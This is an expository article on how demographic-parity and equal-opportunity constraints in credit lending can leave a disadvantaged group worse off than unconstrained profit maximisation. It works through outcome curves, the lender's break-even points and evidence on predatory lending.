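# When fairness constraints on selection rates leave a disadvantaged group worse off than unconstrained utility maximisation

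## The two fairness rules and what it means for them to do harm

Banks, employers and universities often choose among applicants using a score that estimates how likely each person is to succeed if selected. When one group has lower scores than another, an institution that picks the most promising applicants will usually accept a smaller share of the lower-scoring group. Fairness constraints are rules meant to narrow this gap. Demographic parity requires the institution to select the same share of each group. Equal opportunity requires it to select the same share of the people in each group who would succeed.

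*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) showed that either rule, though appealing as protection for the group with less access, can leave that group worse off, on average, than it would be if the institution maximised profit. The paper's main example was lending, which remains the usual setting for the problem.

### Scores and the bank's single cut-off

For a lender, success means repayment. Each credit score x goes with a success probability ρ(x), the chance that a borrower with that score repays. If the bank gains u₊ from a repaid loan and takes a loss u₋ (a negative number) on a default, its expected profit from lending at score x is

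u(x) = u₊ρ(x) + u₋(1 − ρ(x)).

The bank should lend whenever this is positive. With a gain of 1 and a loss of 4, that happens when the chance of repayment exceeds 80%, the bank's break-even point. The break-even point tends to be high in lending because a default can cost the bank the amount it lent, while a repaid loan earns only the interest. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) report in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that American lenders commonly used a score of 620 as the cut-off for prime-rate loans, and that about 82% of people with that score avoided a serious default on any account over the following 18 to 24 months.

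A threshold rule selects everyone whose score exceeds a cut-off. The unconstrained rule is the threshold rule set at the bank's break-even point. A bank with no fairness requirement can do no better than this, and *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) restates the proof. The best cut-off depends on the bank's gains and losses and on the repayment probability at each score, but not on how many people hold each score. So if a given score means the same chance of repayment in both groups, the same cut-off is best for both. If it means a different chance in each group, the bank still has a single break-even probability, but it falls at a different score in each.

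A single cut-off still produces unequal selection rates. Take 100 applicants from a disadvantaged group A and 100 from an advantaged group B, sorted into three score bands:

| Score band | Chance of repayment | Applicants in A | Applicants in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90% | 10 | 40 |
| Middle | 60% | 20 | 30 |
| Low | 20% | 70 | 30 |

A bank with a break-even point of 80% lends only to the high band. It selects 10% of group A and 40% of group B, even though it treats people with the same score alike. The whole gap comes from the difference in the groups' score distributions, meaning how each group's members are spread over the possible scores.

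### Demographic parity

Demographic parity requires

P(selected | group A) = P(selected | group B),

or, writing β for a group's selection rate, β_A = β_B. The bank in the example could comply by cutting its lending to B down to 10%, by raising its lending to A up to 40%, or by meeting somewhere between. Its choice depends on the relative size of the groups. Suppose A makes up only a tenth of all applicants. Turning away good borrowers from B would then cost the bank more than making some losing loans in A, so it keeps B at 40 and finds 40 borrowers in A: the 10 in the high band, the 20 in the middle band and 10 drawn by lot from the low band.

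Much of the case for demographic parity is its simplicity. *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) attributes its appeal to the picture it gives of a world where decisions do not depend on a sensitive attribute such as race, but also warns of serious design flaws. The rule has a better justification when flawed or biased measurement has made the data on who succeeded untrustworthy. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) recommends it in that case, since it does not use those data. Telling the bank to ignore group membership would not be enough. Hardt and colleagues pointed out that a model can often reconstruct group membership from other features, and the bank in the example was already ignoring it.

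Hardt and colleagues had two objections to demographic parity, both of which they traced to earlier work. First, a bank can satisfy the rule by accepting qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as long as it accepts the same percentage of each group. This can happen without ill will when the bank has little data on the smaller group. Second, the rule forbids even a perfect predictor when the groups repay at different rates.

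### Equal opportunity

Their own proposal was to compare only the people who would succeed:

P(selected | would repay, group A) = P(selected | would repay, group B).

The quantity on each side is the group's true positive rate. With π(x) for the share of a group at score x and τ(x) for the share of those people whom the bank selects, it equals

TPR = Σ π(x)ρ(x)τ(x) / Σ π(x)ρ(x).

In the example, 60 of the 100 applicants in B would repay a loan (36 in the high band, 18 in the middle and 6 in the low). Under the unconstrained rule, the bank lends to the 36 in the high band, a true positive rate of 60%. In A, 35 applicants would repay, and the bank lends to 9 of them, or 26%. To raise A's rate to 60%, the bank has to lend to 21 of the 35, so it lends to everyone in A's high and middle bands. That takes 30 loans, compared with 40 under demographic parity.

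The name echoed a White House report of the same year, which had called for "equal opportunity by design" in areas such as credit scoring. Hardt and colleagues argued that people who pay back loans should have the same chance of getting one whatever group they belong to. A perfect predictor always satisfies this rule, so the rule reduces profit less as prediction improves. They also argued that a bank maximising profit gives fewer loans to a small group that its score predicts badly, and has little reason to fix this. Under equal opportunity, the bank bears the cost of its poor predictions and can lower that cost by investing in better ones.

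"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" tests the rules on a Federal Reserve sample of 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, for a lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers repay. Equal opportunity kept 92.8% of the maximum profit and demographic parity kept 69.8%. Under the profit-maximising cut-offs, Black applicants who would not have defaulted had a much harder time qualifying than other such applicants, while under demographic parity the reverse was true. The paper compares access and profit but does not follow what happened to borrowers after they received loans, and it presents its criterion as a way to detect possible unfairness, not as proof of fairness.

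Both rules usually force the bank to use a lower cut-off for A than for B. The most profitable way to satisfy either one is still a threshold rule within each group. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) and *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) both treat this result as settled. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), which studied the detention of criminal defendants, concluded that, in practice, the prevailing definitions of fairness require race-specific thresholds, which the law may not allow.

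### When selection hurts the person selected

So far we have treated a loan as a benefit, but it may not be one for a borrower who defaults. Default damages the borrower's credit record and can lead to the debt being collected from their wages. Liberty Street Economics, the research blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reported in 2026 that the credit scores of Americans who had defaulted on federal student loans had dropped by 91 points on average. This figure doesn't compare their scores with what they would have been had the same people never borrowed, but it suggests that the penalty is large.

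Liu and colleagues built this into their model by giving the borrower a gain and a loss of their own. If repayment raises a score by c₊ and default changes it by c₋ (again negative), the expected change for a borrower at score x is

Δ(x) = c₊ρ(x) + c₋(1 − ρ(x)),

and the change in a group's mean score is Δμ = Σ π(x)τ(x)Δ(x). People whom the bank turns down contribute nothing to the sum. In their simulations they set the gain at 75 points and the loss at 150, which puts the group's break-even point at a repayment chance of two thirds. Below that, a loan lowers the borrower's expected score.

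Applied to the 100 applicants in group A, these figures give:

| Rule | Loans in A | Expected repayments | Expected defaults | Change in A's mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 10 | 9 | 1 | +5.25 |
| Equal opportunity | 30 | 21 | 9 | +2.25 |
| Demographic parity | 40 | 23 | 17 | −8.25 |

A rule does active harm to a group if the group's mean outcome falls below what it was before the decisions, that is, if Δμ is negative. It does relative harm if the mean outcome is lower than it would have been under the unconstrained rule. Here demographic parity does both. Equal opportunity does relative harm only: group A ends up better off than it started, though by less than if the bank had been left alone. (I.e. +2.25 against +5.25. Other figures would have put equal opportunity ahead.)

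An assessor should treat relative harm and active harm as separate questions. Relative harm alone means that the group has forgone some improvement, which a regulator might reasonably accept in exchange for wider access to credit. Active harm is harder to defend, because the group would have done better if the bank had made it no loans.

A rule can also do one kind of harm without the other. Liu and colleagues assumed that any loan the bank expects to profit from also raises the borrower's expected score, meaning that the bank's break-even point is higher than the borrower's. Under that assumption, the unconstrained rule never does active harm, and any rule that does active harm also does relative harm. But a lender might earn so much in fees that it profits from borrowers who are likely to default. If its unconstrained rule lowered group A's mean score by 5 points, a constraint that reduced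 the fall to 2 points would be a relative improvement but would still do active harm.

Both definitions concern averages, so a rule that lowers a group's mean can still benefit some of its members a good deal. In the example, demographic parity produces 14 more borrowers who repay and gain than the unconstrained rule does, and 16 more who default.

### The 2018 finding

Liu and colleagues proved that, over a single round of decisions, demographic parity and equal opportunity can each improve, leave unchanged or lower the disadvantaged group's mean score, while the unconstrained rule, under the assumption just described, cannot lower it. They found settings in which demographic parity does harm and equal opportunity helps, and settings in which the reverse is true, so neither constraint is always safer. In a simulation on the 2003 credit data, with a bank that lost four times as much on a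 default as it gained on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the mean score of Black borrowers and equal opportunity did not. When the bank's loss was ten times its gain, neither rule lowered it. The score distributions were real, but the 75-point gain and 150-point penalty in borrowers' scores were assumptions, so the simulation shows that harm is possible under plausible conditions, not how often it occurs. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, reaches the same conclusion as the original paper, that nobody can foresee the effect of a fairness rule without modelling what happens after the decision.

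In these results, the fairness rules do harm mainly by making the bank select too many people from group A. To equalise the rates, the bank lends to people in the group whose scores are so low that a loan can be expected to harm them. *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) correctly describes these as loans that the bank would otherwise have refused because the borrowers were likely to default. Other papers reverse the mechanism. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2018 result and a second paper for the claim that short-term fairness can reduce a disadvantaged group's welfare by denying its members opportunities. This can happen under equal opportunity, which for certain score distributions leads the bank to select fewer people from group A than it would without the constraint. But a refusal doesn't change a person's score in the model, so under the same assumption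 about break-even points this can only do relative harm. The mistake matters in practice because anyone who attributes the harm to too few loans will want to recommend more lending.

Someone judging a proposed constraint therefore has a number of things to find out, and it helps to take them in this order:

1. How does group A's mean outcome change as the bank selects more of the group (its outcome curve), and where on that curve does the unconstrained rule already put it?
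2. Would equal selection rates push lending to group A past the point of harm?
3. Would equal opportunity make the bank select too many people from group A, or too few?
4. What do the two score distributions look like, especially around the cut-offs?
5. How good are the inputs? Scores may contain errors, rejection may have costs of its own, and there may be little evidence on people near the margin.
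6. Could the constraint hurt group A in some other way?
7. What changes once the bank repeats its decisions and people respond to them?
8. Which rule, given all this, would avoid harming the group, and could the bank lawfully use it?

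## Drawing the outcome curve and placing the unconstrained rule on it

An outcome curve plots the change in a group's mean score against the share of the group that the bank selects. To draw one, an assessor needs to know how many members of the group have each score, how likely people with that score are to repay, and how much repayment and default each change a borrower's score. The bank's own gains and losses determine where on the curve a bank with no fairness requirement will stop lending, but they don't affect the curve's shape.

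### The one-step model

Liu and colleagues combined these inputs in a model of a single round of decisions. As before, the change in a group's mean score is Δμ = Σ π(x)τ(x)Δ(x), where π(x) is the share of the group at score x and τ(x) the share of those people whom the institution selects. The institution's expected utility per applicant from the group is

U = Σ π(x)τ(x)u(x).

The institution's total utility is the average of the two groups' U, weighted by their shares of all applicants. The formulas for U and Δμ are the same except that, for each person selected, U counts u(x) and Δμ counts Δ(x). The institution chooses τ to maximise its utility, and that choice determines the group's Δμ.

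The model assumes that the success probability ρ depends on a person's score and not on their group, and it leaves out any harm from being rejected. Liu and colleagues modelled only one round of selection because the designer of a selection system usually knows when they will next evaluate and perhaps redesign it. They also thought that changes in the wider economy might outweigh the effect of selection over longer periods.

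The same formulas fit other settings if the symbols change meaning. For an advertiser, x might be a person's interest in a product, and uninterested people who see the advertisement may like the product less afterwards. For a college, x might be an applicant's preparation, u the donations or ratings that follow from a student's success, and Δ the effect of admission on the student's later prospects. Liu and colleagues doubted that a single score could hold enough information about a student. Δ would also be much harder to measure for a college than for a bank, which can look up its borrowers' credit scores a year later.

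### The running example

Three score bands were enough to show that harm is possible, but they are too coarse for drawing a curve, so the example has five from here on. The bank still gains 1 or loses 4, and the borrower still gains 75 points or loses 150. The two groups' score distributions are hypothetical.

| Band | Chance of repayment | Bank's expected gain per loan | Expected score change per loan | Share of A | Share of B |
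|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | +0.75 | +63.75 | 10% | 50% |
| 2 | 85% | +0.25 | +41.25 | 10% | 25% |
| 3 | 75% | −0.25 | +18.75 | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 60% | −1.00 | −15.00 | 20% | 10% |
| 5 | 40% | −2.00 | −60.00 | 50% | 5% |

The break-even points are therefore still 80% for the bank and 66.7% for the group. The general formulas are −u₋/(u₊ − u₋) for the bank and −c₋/(c₊ − c₋) for the group. Band 3 lies between the two break-even points, so a loan there loses the bank money on average but raises the borrower's expected score.

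The unconstrained bank lends to bands 1 and 2. That comes to 20% of group A and 75% of group B.

### Group A's curve

We draw the curve by starting with nobody selected and adding people from the highest score downwards. The first 10% of group A come from band 1, and each has an expected gain of 63.75 points, so lending to all of them raises the group's mean by 0.10 × 63.75, or about 6.4 points. Band 2 adds another 4.1 and band 3 another 1.9. Lending to all of band 4 lowers the mean by 3 points, and lending to all of band 5 lowers it by another 30.

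| Share of A selected | Change in A's mean score | What happens at this rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +6.4 | Band 1 runs out |
| 20% | +10.5 | The unconstrained bank stops |
| 30% | +12.4 | The curve peaks (β*) |
| 42.5% | +10.5 | The mean is back at its unconstrained level (β̄) |
| 50% | +9.4 | Band 4 runs out |
| 65.6% | 0 | The curve crosses zero (β0) |
| 100% | −20.6 | The bank lends to everyone |

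The best rate, β*, is the one that raises the group's mean score most. The matching rate, β̄, is the higher rate at which the group does exactly as well as it would under the unconstrained rule. In the example, the bank reaches β̄ by lending to everyone in bands 1 to 3 and to 12.5 of the 20 people per hundred in band 4. The band 4 loans lower the group's total score by 12.5 × 15 points per hundred people, which cancels the gain from band 3. The bank reaches the harm threshold, β0, when it has lent to all of band 4 and just under a third of band 5.

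These rates divide the curve into four regions. Below 20%, a rule does relative harm to group A by giving it too few loans. Between 20% and 42.5%, the group does better than under the unconstrained rule. Between 42.5% and 65.6%, it does worse than under the unconstrained rule, though its mean still rises. Above 65.6%, it suffers active harm.

The harm threshold, β0, is a lenient test. Each loan beyond a selection rate of 30% (β*) lowers the borrower's expected score, but the group's mean change stays positive until the bank has made more than twice that many loans. At 65.6%, loans to the top three bands have added 12.4 points for the group, and loans to bands 4 and 5 have removed the same amount. An assessor who cares about individual borrowers as well as the mean should pay more attention to β* than to β0.

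A group may not have all of these rates. Group B's mean rises most, by 44.1, when the bank lends to 85% of the group, and it still rises by 39.6 when the bank lends to everyone, so B has no harm threshold. If even the highest-scoring people in a group are below its break-even point, the group's curve falls from the start and its best rate is zero.

### Why the curve can only bend downwards

The shape of A's curve doesn't depend on the numbers chosen. Suppose the bank has selected a share β of a group and now selects a little more, a further share ε. The new borrowers come from the highest score at which anyone remains. Call this the marginal score, Q(β). Each new borrower has an expected change of Δ(Q(β)), so the group's mean changes by ε × Δ(Q(β)), and the slope of the curve at β is

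slope at β = Δ(Q(β)).

As β rises, the marginal score stays the same or falls. A lower score means a lower chance of repayment, so Δ falls with it. The slope of the curve therefore never increases, which makes the curve concave. With a finite number of scores, the curve consists of straight segments, and the slope drops at each corner, where one score band runs out and the next begins. For group A, the slopes are 63.75, 41.25, 18.75, −15 and −60.

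A concave curve rises to a peak (which may be flat) and then falls, and once it has fallen to zero, it stays below zero at higher selection rates. If the mean is already falling at one selection rate, it will keep falling at every higher rate, so an assessor with patchy data doesn't need to estimate the rest of the curve to know that further lending won't help the group.

The argument relies on the bank selecting applicants from the highest score down. If the bank rejected one applicant and accepted a lower-scoring one from the same group, swapping them would raise both its expected profit and the group's expected mean. Liu and colleagues proved that, for any selection rate, a threshold rule is best for both the bank and the group. The outcome curve is therefore an upper limit on the expected change in the group's mean at each selection rate. Selecting 20% of group A at random would lower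 the group's mean by 4.1 points, while a threshold rule with the same selection rate would raise it by 10.5.

The argument also requires Δ to rise with the score, which may not hold at the ends of the scale. Credit scores in the 2003 data run from 300 to 850, so someone at 850 cannot gain 75 points and someone at 320 cannot lose 150. Liu and colleagues adjusted Δ at the boundaries to allow for this. The effect should be small at the top, because people with very high scores rarely default. At the bottom, it could make the far end of the curve fall less steeply than the middle. This would change the estimate of how much harm a very generous rule does, but not where the curve peaks.

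### Why the unconstrained rule does no active harm

Group A's mean rises by 10.5 points under the unconstrained rule. Under the assumption that Liu and colleagues made about profitable loans, it could not have fallen. In symbols, the assumption is that u(x) > 0 implies Δ(x) > 0. The proof, of what they call Proposition 3.1, takes three steps:

1. The unconstrained bank selects nobody with u(x) < 0, because dropping such a person would raise its expected utility.
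2. Everyone it does select therefore has u(x) > 0 and, by the assumption, Δ(x) > 0.
3. Δμ is the sum of π(x)τ(x)Δ(x) over the scores. Shares and probabilities cannot be negative, so no term in the sum is negative, and neither is the total.

(Step 2 passes over people with u(x) exactly zero, whom the bank can take or leave. In the linear model they do no damage, because the bank's break-even point is no lower than the group's.)

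The proof doesn't use the score distribution, so the result holds for any group, however low its scores. The last person the unconstrained bank selects still has a positive Δ, so by the slope formula the outcome curve has not yet started to fall. A profit-maximising bank will therefore lend to group A at or below the rate that is best for the group. In the example, the bank stops at 20% when the group would do best at 30%, so a fairness rule could help the group by raising the rate towards 30%.

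A rule can avoid active harm without helping a group, though. If every member of a group were in band 3, the unconstrained bank would lend to none of them. Their mean score would not change, which satisfies the proposition, but lending to all of them would have raised it by 18.75 points.

In the linear model, the assumption holds if the ratio of the loss from a default to the gain from repayment is higher for the bank than for the borrower. In the example, the ratios are 4 for the bank and 2 for the borrower. Liu and colleagues thought this normal because a bank has so much to lose on a default, which is a good reason to expect a high ratio for the bank but doesn't establish a low one for the borrower. A gain of 75 points from a single repaid loan seems large. Suppose the gain were only 20 points and a default lowered the score by 91, the average drop among the student-loan defaulters mentioned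 earlier. The borrower's ratio would then be about 4.6, and the group's break-even point would be 82%, slightly above the bank's. The assumption would be false even for an ordinary bank that didn't look predatory, because the bank would make some loans that it expected to profit from but that lowered the borrower's expected score. These loans would be few and each would do little damage, so the group's mean would probably still rise.

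### Four kinds of score

The signs of u and Δ determine whether a loan at a given score is worth making, and for whom. The names below for the four combinations follow *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (Jabbari and Wang, 2026).

| | The borrower's expected score rises | The borrower's expected score falls |
|---|---|---|
| **The bank expects a profit** | Profitable and improving: bands 1 and 2 | Extractive: none |
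| **The bank expects a loss** | Investment: band 3 | Unprofitable and degrading: bands 4 and 5 |

The unconstrained bank lends to everyone whose score is profitable and improving, and to anyone whose score is extractive. A rule that makes it lend more to group A will first add applicants with investment scores, whose loans help the group but lose the bank money, and then those with degrading scores, whose loans hurt both. Only 10% of group A is in the investment band, while 70% is in the degrading bands, so a constraint can help the group by adding a few loans but can easily add too many.

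In the linear model, a lender cannot face both investment and extractive scores. Investment scores lie above the group's break-even point and below the lender's, so they exist only if the lender's break-even point is higher, while extractive scores exist only if it is lower. An extractive lender refuses only people whose repayment chance is below its own break-even point, and therefore below the group's, so none of them would have benefited on average from its loan. Making such a lender accept more of group A can only lower the group's mean.

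### A lender that profits from loans that damage the borrower

We can see what happens to the baseline when the assumption fails by changing only the lender's loss on a default, leaving the two groups and the score changes as they are. A lender that can seize and resell a car, charge late fees and pursue the borrower for the remaining debt may lose much less than four times its gain from a repaid loan.

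| Lender's loss on a default | Its break-even point | Share of A selected | Change in A's mean | Share of B selected | Change in B's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 20% | +10.5 | 75% | +42.2 |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | +9.4 | 95% | +42.6 |
| 0.5 | 33.3% | 100% | −20.6 | 100% | +39.6 |

When the lender loses only as much on a default as it gains from repayment, band 4 becomes extractive and the assumption fails. The unconstrained rule still does group A no active harm, because the gains in the top three bands outweigh the losses in band 4. So active harm is possible, but not certain, when the assumption fails. In this example, it begins once the lender's loss on a default is less than two thirds of its gain from repayment, because band 5 then becomes profitable too.

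With a loss of 0.5, the lender accepts everyone. For every 100 applicants from group A, it expects to earn as much as it would from 36 repaid loans. About a third of that profit comes from the 70 loans in bands 4 and 5, which lower the group's mean by 33 points. Group B's mean rises by 39.6 points because most of its members are likely to repay. The gap between the two groups' means widens by 60 points in one round.

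This lender would also pass an audit for either fairness rule. It selects 100% of each group, which satisfies demographic parity, and therefore 100% of the people in each group who would repay, which satisfies equal opportunity.

Relative harm also stops being a useful test here, because it compares a rule with a baseline that is itself harmful. A requirement that cut the lender's selection rate in group A from 100% to 70% would improve the group's outcome by 18 points but still leave its mean 2.6 points lower than before the loans. Even a total ban on lending to the group would count as a relative improvement. For a lender like this, the sensible comparisons are with no lending and with the group's best selection rate, which remains 30%.

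### Evidence that such lending exists

The closest recent match is Credit Acceptance, a Michigan company that finances car purchases for people with poor credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, and New York's attorney general sued it in January 2023 (CFPB, *Credit Acceptance Corporation*). They alleged that the company predicted it would not collect the full amount on almost four in ten of its loans, and that it profited through aggressive debt collection while borrowers ended up with ruined credit (Mother Jones, *New York Teams Up With the Feds to Sue Subprime Auto King*, 2023). The company allegedly made money from people who could not pay by repossessing the car, reselling it and pursuing the original buyer for the balance (Michigan Public, 2023). The plaintiffs said borrowers were paying interest of 38% or more once hidden fees were counted.

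In the model, resale and collection reduce the lender's loss on a default, which lowers the lender's break-even point. Repossession and lawsuits increase the borrower's loss, which raises the group's break-even point. Both changes make the assumption less likely to hold.

The company also made its own forecasts, scoring each loan by the percentage it expected to collect from all sources. In some cases it did not expect to recover even the principal, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces $694 Million Multistate Settlement With Subprime Auto Lender* (2026). Those loans do not prove extraction by themselves, because a loan that returns less than its principal would ordinarily lose money. The four in ten loans that the company expected to fall short of full payment are better evidence, because a lender that charges 38% can profit without collecting everything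 it is owed.

None of this has been through a trial. The federal regulator withdrew from the case in April 2025, and Credit Acceptance denied wrongdoing when it settled with 40 states and Washington, D.C. in September 2026. Claims Journal's *Credit Acceptance Reaches $710M Predatory Auto Lending Settlement With Most States* (2026) reports that the company agreed to forgive $634 million owed by more than 55,000 borrowers and to pay $60 million in restitution to others. Under the settlement, if certain high-risk loans default within 12 or 18 months, the company must waive 95% of the debt and may not sue for it. That makes an early default more expensive for the lender and less damaging for the borrower, which moves the two break-even points back towards the order that Liu and colleagues assumed.

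The lawsuit concerned one company's conduct and did not measure the average effect of its loans on borrowers. The best evidence on average effects comes from British payday lending. *How Do Payday Loans Affect Borrowers?* (Gathergood, Guttman-Kenney and Hunt, 2019) matched 99% of the payday loans approved in the United Kingdom over two years to the borrowers' credit files. An earlier presentation of the research, *How do payday loans affect consumer finances?*, explains the method, which compares applicants just above and just below the lenders' own credit-score cut-offs. These applicants are nearly alike, except that those above the cut-off get the loan, so later differences between them are probably due to the loan. Borrowers had more cash for a short while, but in the following months the loans caused a persistent increase in defaults and led borrowers to exceed their overdraft limits.

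A comparison at the cut-off estimates the slope of the outcome curve at the lender's chosen selection rate. Under the assumption, that slope cannot be negative. If defaults are a fair measure of how borrowers fare, the slope was negative here, and the lenders had exceeded the selection rate that was best for their customers. The comparison does not measure the curve's height, so it cannot show whether payday loans harmed borrowers as a whole or only those near the cut-off. Research on American payday borrowers has found effects on credit scores close to zero, so the British result may not hold elsewhere.

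A loan can also lower a borrower's score without any default. Liberman, Paravisini and Pathania (2023), in *High-cost debt and perceived creditworthiness*, found that loans from a high-cost lender in the United Kingdom reduced applicants' credit scores and their later access to bank credit, even though the loans had no effect on whether they repaid their debts. Other lenders apparently took the loan itself as a bad sign. The model omits this effect, but it is easy to add by subtracting a fixed amount from Δ at every score. In the running example, subtracting 30 points would raise the group's break-even point from 66.7% to 80%, level with the bank's. A larger deduction would raise it above the bank's and break the assumption.

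Liberman and colleagues found no such effect among applicants whom lenders had already marked as high risk. For this kind of harm, the borrowers with the lowest scores may have the least left to lose, whereas in the model they lose the most. An assessor dealing with a high-cost lender should therefore estimate Δ separately for each range of scores before relying on a single-peaked curve.

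## Demographic parity: when equal selection rates go past the point of harm

Demographic parity requires the same selection rate for both groups, so its effect on A depends on where that rate falls on A's outcome curve. In the running example, with the bank's loss on a default set back to 4, the unconstrained bank lends to 20% of A and 75% of B. A does worse than under the unconstrained rule if the common rate exceeds 42.5%, and worse than before any lending if it exceeds 65.6%. Parity could therefore help or harm A, depending on which common rate is most profitable for the bank.

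### How the bank chooses the common rate

At any common rate β, the bank does best by taking the highest scores in each group, so β is the only thing left for it to choose. Its expected utility per applicant is

U(β) = g_A·U_A(β) + g_B·U_B(β),

where g_A and g_B are the groups' population shares, and U_A(β) and U_B(β) are the utilities per applicant from lending to the top β of each group. As with the outcome curve, raising β slightly brings in borrowers from each group's marginal score, Q_A(β) or Q_B(β). The bank's utility changes in proportion to the weighted sum of what it expects to make on them, so it should keep raising β as long as

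g_A·u(Q_A(β)) + g_B·u(Q_B(β)) > 0.

Liu and colleagues proved this as Theorem 6.1. U is concave for the same reason that the outcome curve is, so once the sum turns negative it stays negative, and the bank's best rate is where it turns. If the sum is zero over a range of rates, all of them are equally profitable, so the theorem describes an interval of best rates, though the interval is usually a single point.

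Beyond 20%, the bank expects to lose money on every further loan to group A. It makes these loans because the rule only lets it lend to more of group B if it also lends to more of group A, and the profit on each additional B borrower covers the loss on the corresponding A borrower. The table shows the common rate rising through the score bands.

| Common rate rises | Bank's gain per extra loan in A | Bank's gain per extra loan in B | Worth doing if A's population share is |
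|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 10% | +0.75 | +0.75 | anything |
| 10% to 20% | +0.25 | +0.75 | anything |
| 20% to 30% | −0.25 | +0.75 | below 75% |
| 30% to 50% | −1.00 | +0.75 | below 42.9% |
| 50% to 75% | −2.00 | +0.25 | below 11.1% |
| 75% to 85% | −2.00 | −0.25 | never |

If 100 of 1,000 applicants belong to A, raising the common rate from 50% to 75% adds 25 loans in A, which lose the bank 50, and 225 in B, which earn it 56.25. The bank gains 6.25 overall, so it raises the rate to 75%, where B's profitable borrowers run out. For group A, the first 50% of loans raise the mean by 9.4 points. The next 25% all go to people in band 5, who lose 60 points each on average, which lowers the group's mean by 15 points. A ends up 5.6 points below where it started.

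If A instead makes up 180 of the 1,000, the share Liu and colleagues used for Black borrowers in their simulation, raising the selection rate from 30% to 50% loses the bank 36 on A but earns it 123 on B. Going from 50% to 75% would lose it 90 on 45 more loans in A and earn it only 51.25 on 205 more in B, so the bank stops at 50%. A's mean rises by 9.4 points, about a point less than under the unconstrained rule.

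If the groups are the same size, the bank chooses an even lower common rate. Between 30% and 50%, it would lose 100 on A and earn only 75 on B, so it stops at 30%, which happens to be the best rate for A.

| A's population share | Common rate | Change in A's mean | Change in B's mean | Effect on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 11.1% | 75% | −5.6 | +42.2 | Active harm |
| 11.1% to 42.9% | 50% | +9.4 | +31.9 | Relative harm |
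| 42.9% to 75% | 30% | +12.4 | +19.1 | Relative improvement |
| Above 75% | 20% | +10.5 | +12.8 | None |

(Without the constraint, A's mean rises by 10.5 and B's by 42.2.)

The second row is arguably the strangest, because at a population share of 18%, parity leaves group A, group B and the bank all worse off on average than without it. The bank's profit falls by about a quarter. The rule achieves equal access to loans, which a regulator may value for its own sake, but the regulator can't justify the rule here by its effect on credit scores.

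### Why a small group fares worst

The bank applies one selection rate to both groups, so the larger group has more influence on that rate. Bad loans to a small group also cost the bank little in total. Liu and colleagues describe a small population share as a form of disadvantage in its own right.

We can also see this in the cut-offs. With a gain of 1 and a loss of 4, the bank's expected profit on a loan is five times the amount by which the repayment chance exceeds 80%. If scores varied smoothly instead of falling into bands, the sum in Theorem 6.1 would be zero at the best rate, and the repayment chances at the two cut-offs would satisfy

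80% − ρ_A = (g_B / g_A) × (ρ_B − 80%).

When A makes up a tenth of applicants, B's share is nine times A's, so the bank lowers A's cut-off by nine percentage points for each point it raises B's. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) derives the same pattern for classifiers in general, showing that under demographic parity each group's cut-off moves in inverse proportion to the group's share of the population.

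g_A is group A's share of the people the rule covers, which may be very different from its share of the country's population. Suppose a bank had to equalise selection rates separately in each branch, and the groups' score distributions were the same everywhere. In the running example, parity would do active harm to A in a branch where it made up 5% of applicants, but would help A in a branch where it made up half. An assessor should therefore find out at what level the rule applies before estimating g_A.

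### A floor and a ceiling

Whatever the population shares, the common rate cannot fall below A's unconstrained rate or exceed B's. If it were below A's rate, the next person selected from either group would be profitable, because the unconstrained bank selects even more of B than of A. Both terms in the sum would then be positive, so the bank would raise the rate. Above B's rate, both terms are negative, so the bank would lower it.

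Yang, Chang and Chen (2026), in *Fairness May Backfire*, obtained a more general version of this result without assuming any particular distribution of scores. They found that when an institution may use group membership in its decisions, a fairness constraint never raises the cut-off for the disadvantaged group and never lowers it for the advantaged one. This holds for exact parity and for parity within a tolerance. They agree with Liu and colleagues on what the bank does, but conclude that fairness in this setting never harms the disadvantaged group, because they treat being selected as the favourable outcome. Lending to more of A therefore counts as an improvement by definition, so applying their conclusion to a lending case requires checking that the extra loans would be good for the people who get them. Yang and colleagues also found that if the bank cannot set a separate cut-off for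 each group, a constraint can move both groups' outcomes in the same direction, up or down.

An assessor can use the ceiling as a quick test. The common rate lies somewhere between the two unconstrained rates, and A's outcome curve is concave, so the curve's lowest point in that range is at one end. If selecting A at B's current rate would still raise A's mean, and the unconstrained rule does no active harm, then parity cannot do active harm at any population share. If A would do at least as well at B's rate as it does now, parity cannot do relative harm either. The test requires A's outcome curve and the two current selection rates, but not the bank's profit figures or the size of either group. The running example fails this test because lending to 75% of A lowers the group's mean. Parity will therefore do harm if A's share of the population is small enough, but may not otherwise.

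### The conditions for help and for harm

Liu and colleagues state in Corollary 3.2(a) that parity can benefit A under two conditions. The unconstrained bank must select a larger share of B than of A, and it must stop lending to A while A's outcome curve is still rising, which leaves a gap between A's unconstrained rate and the matching rate, β̄. For some range of A's population share, the common rate then falls inside this gap, and parity does A more good than the unconstrained rule. In the example, the range runs from 42.9% to 75%. If B's unconstrained rate is below β̄, the range has no lower limit, because the common rate cannot exceed B's unconstrained rate and so stays out of the harmful region even when A is tiny.

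Corollary 3.3 is about harm. Choose any selection rate β between the two unconstrained rates. If A's population share is small enough, the common rate will be higher than β. To find out how small, we set the sum in Theorem 6.1 to zero and solve for A's share:

g₀ = u(Q_B(β)) / [u(Q_B(β)) − u(Q_A(β))].

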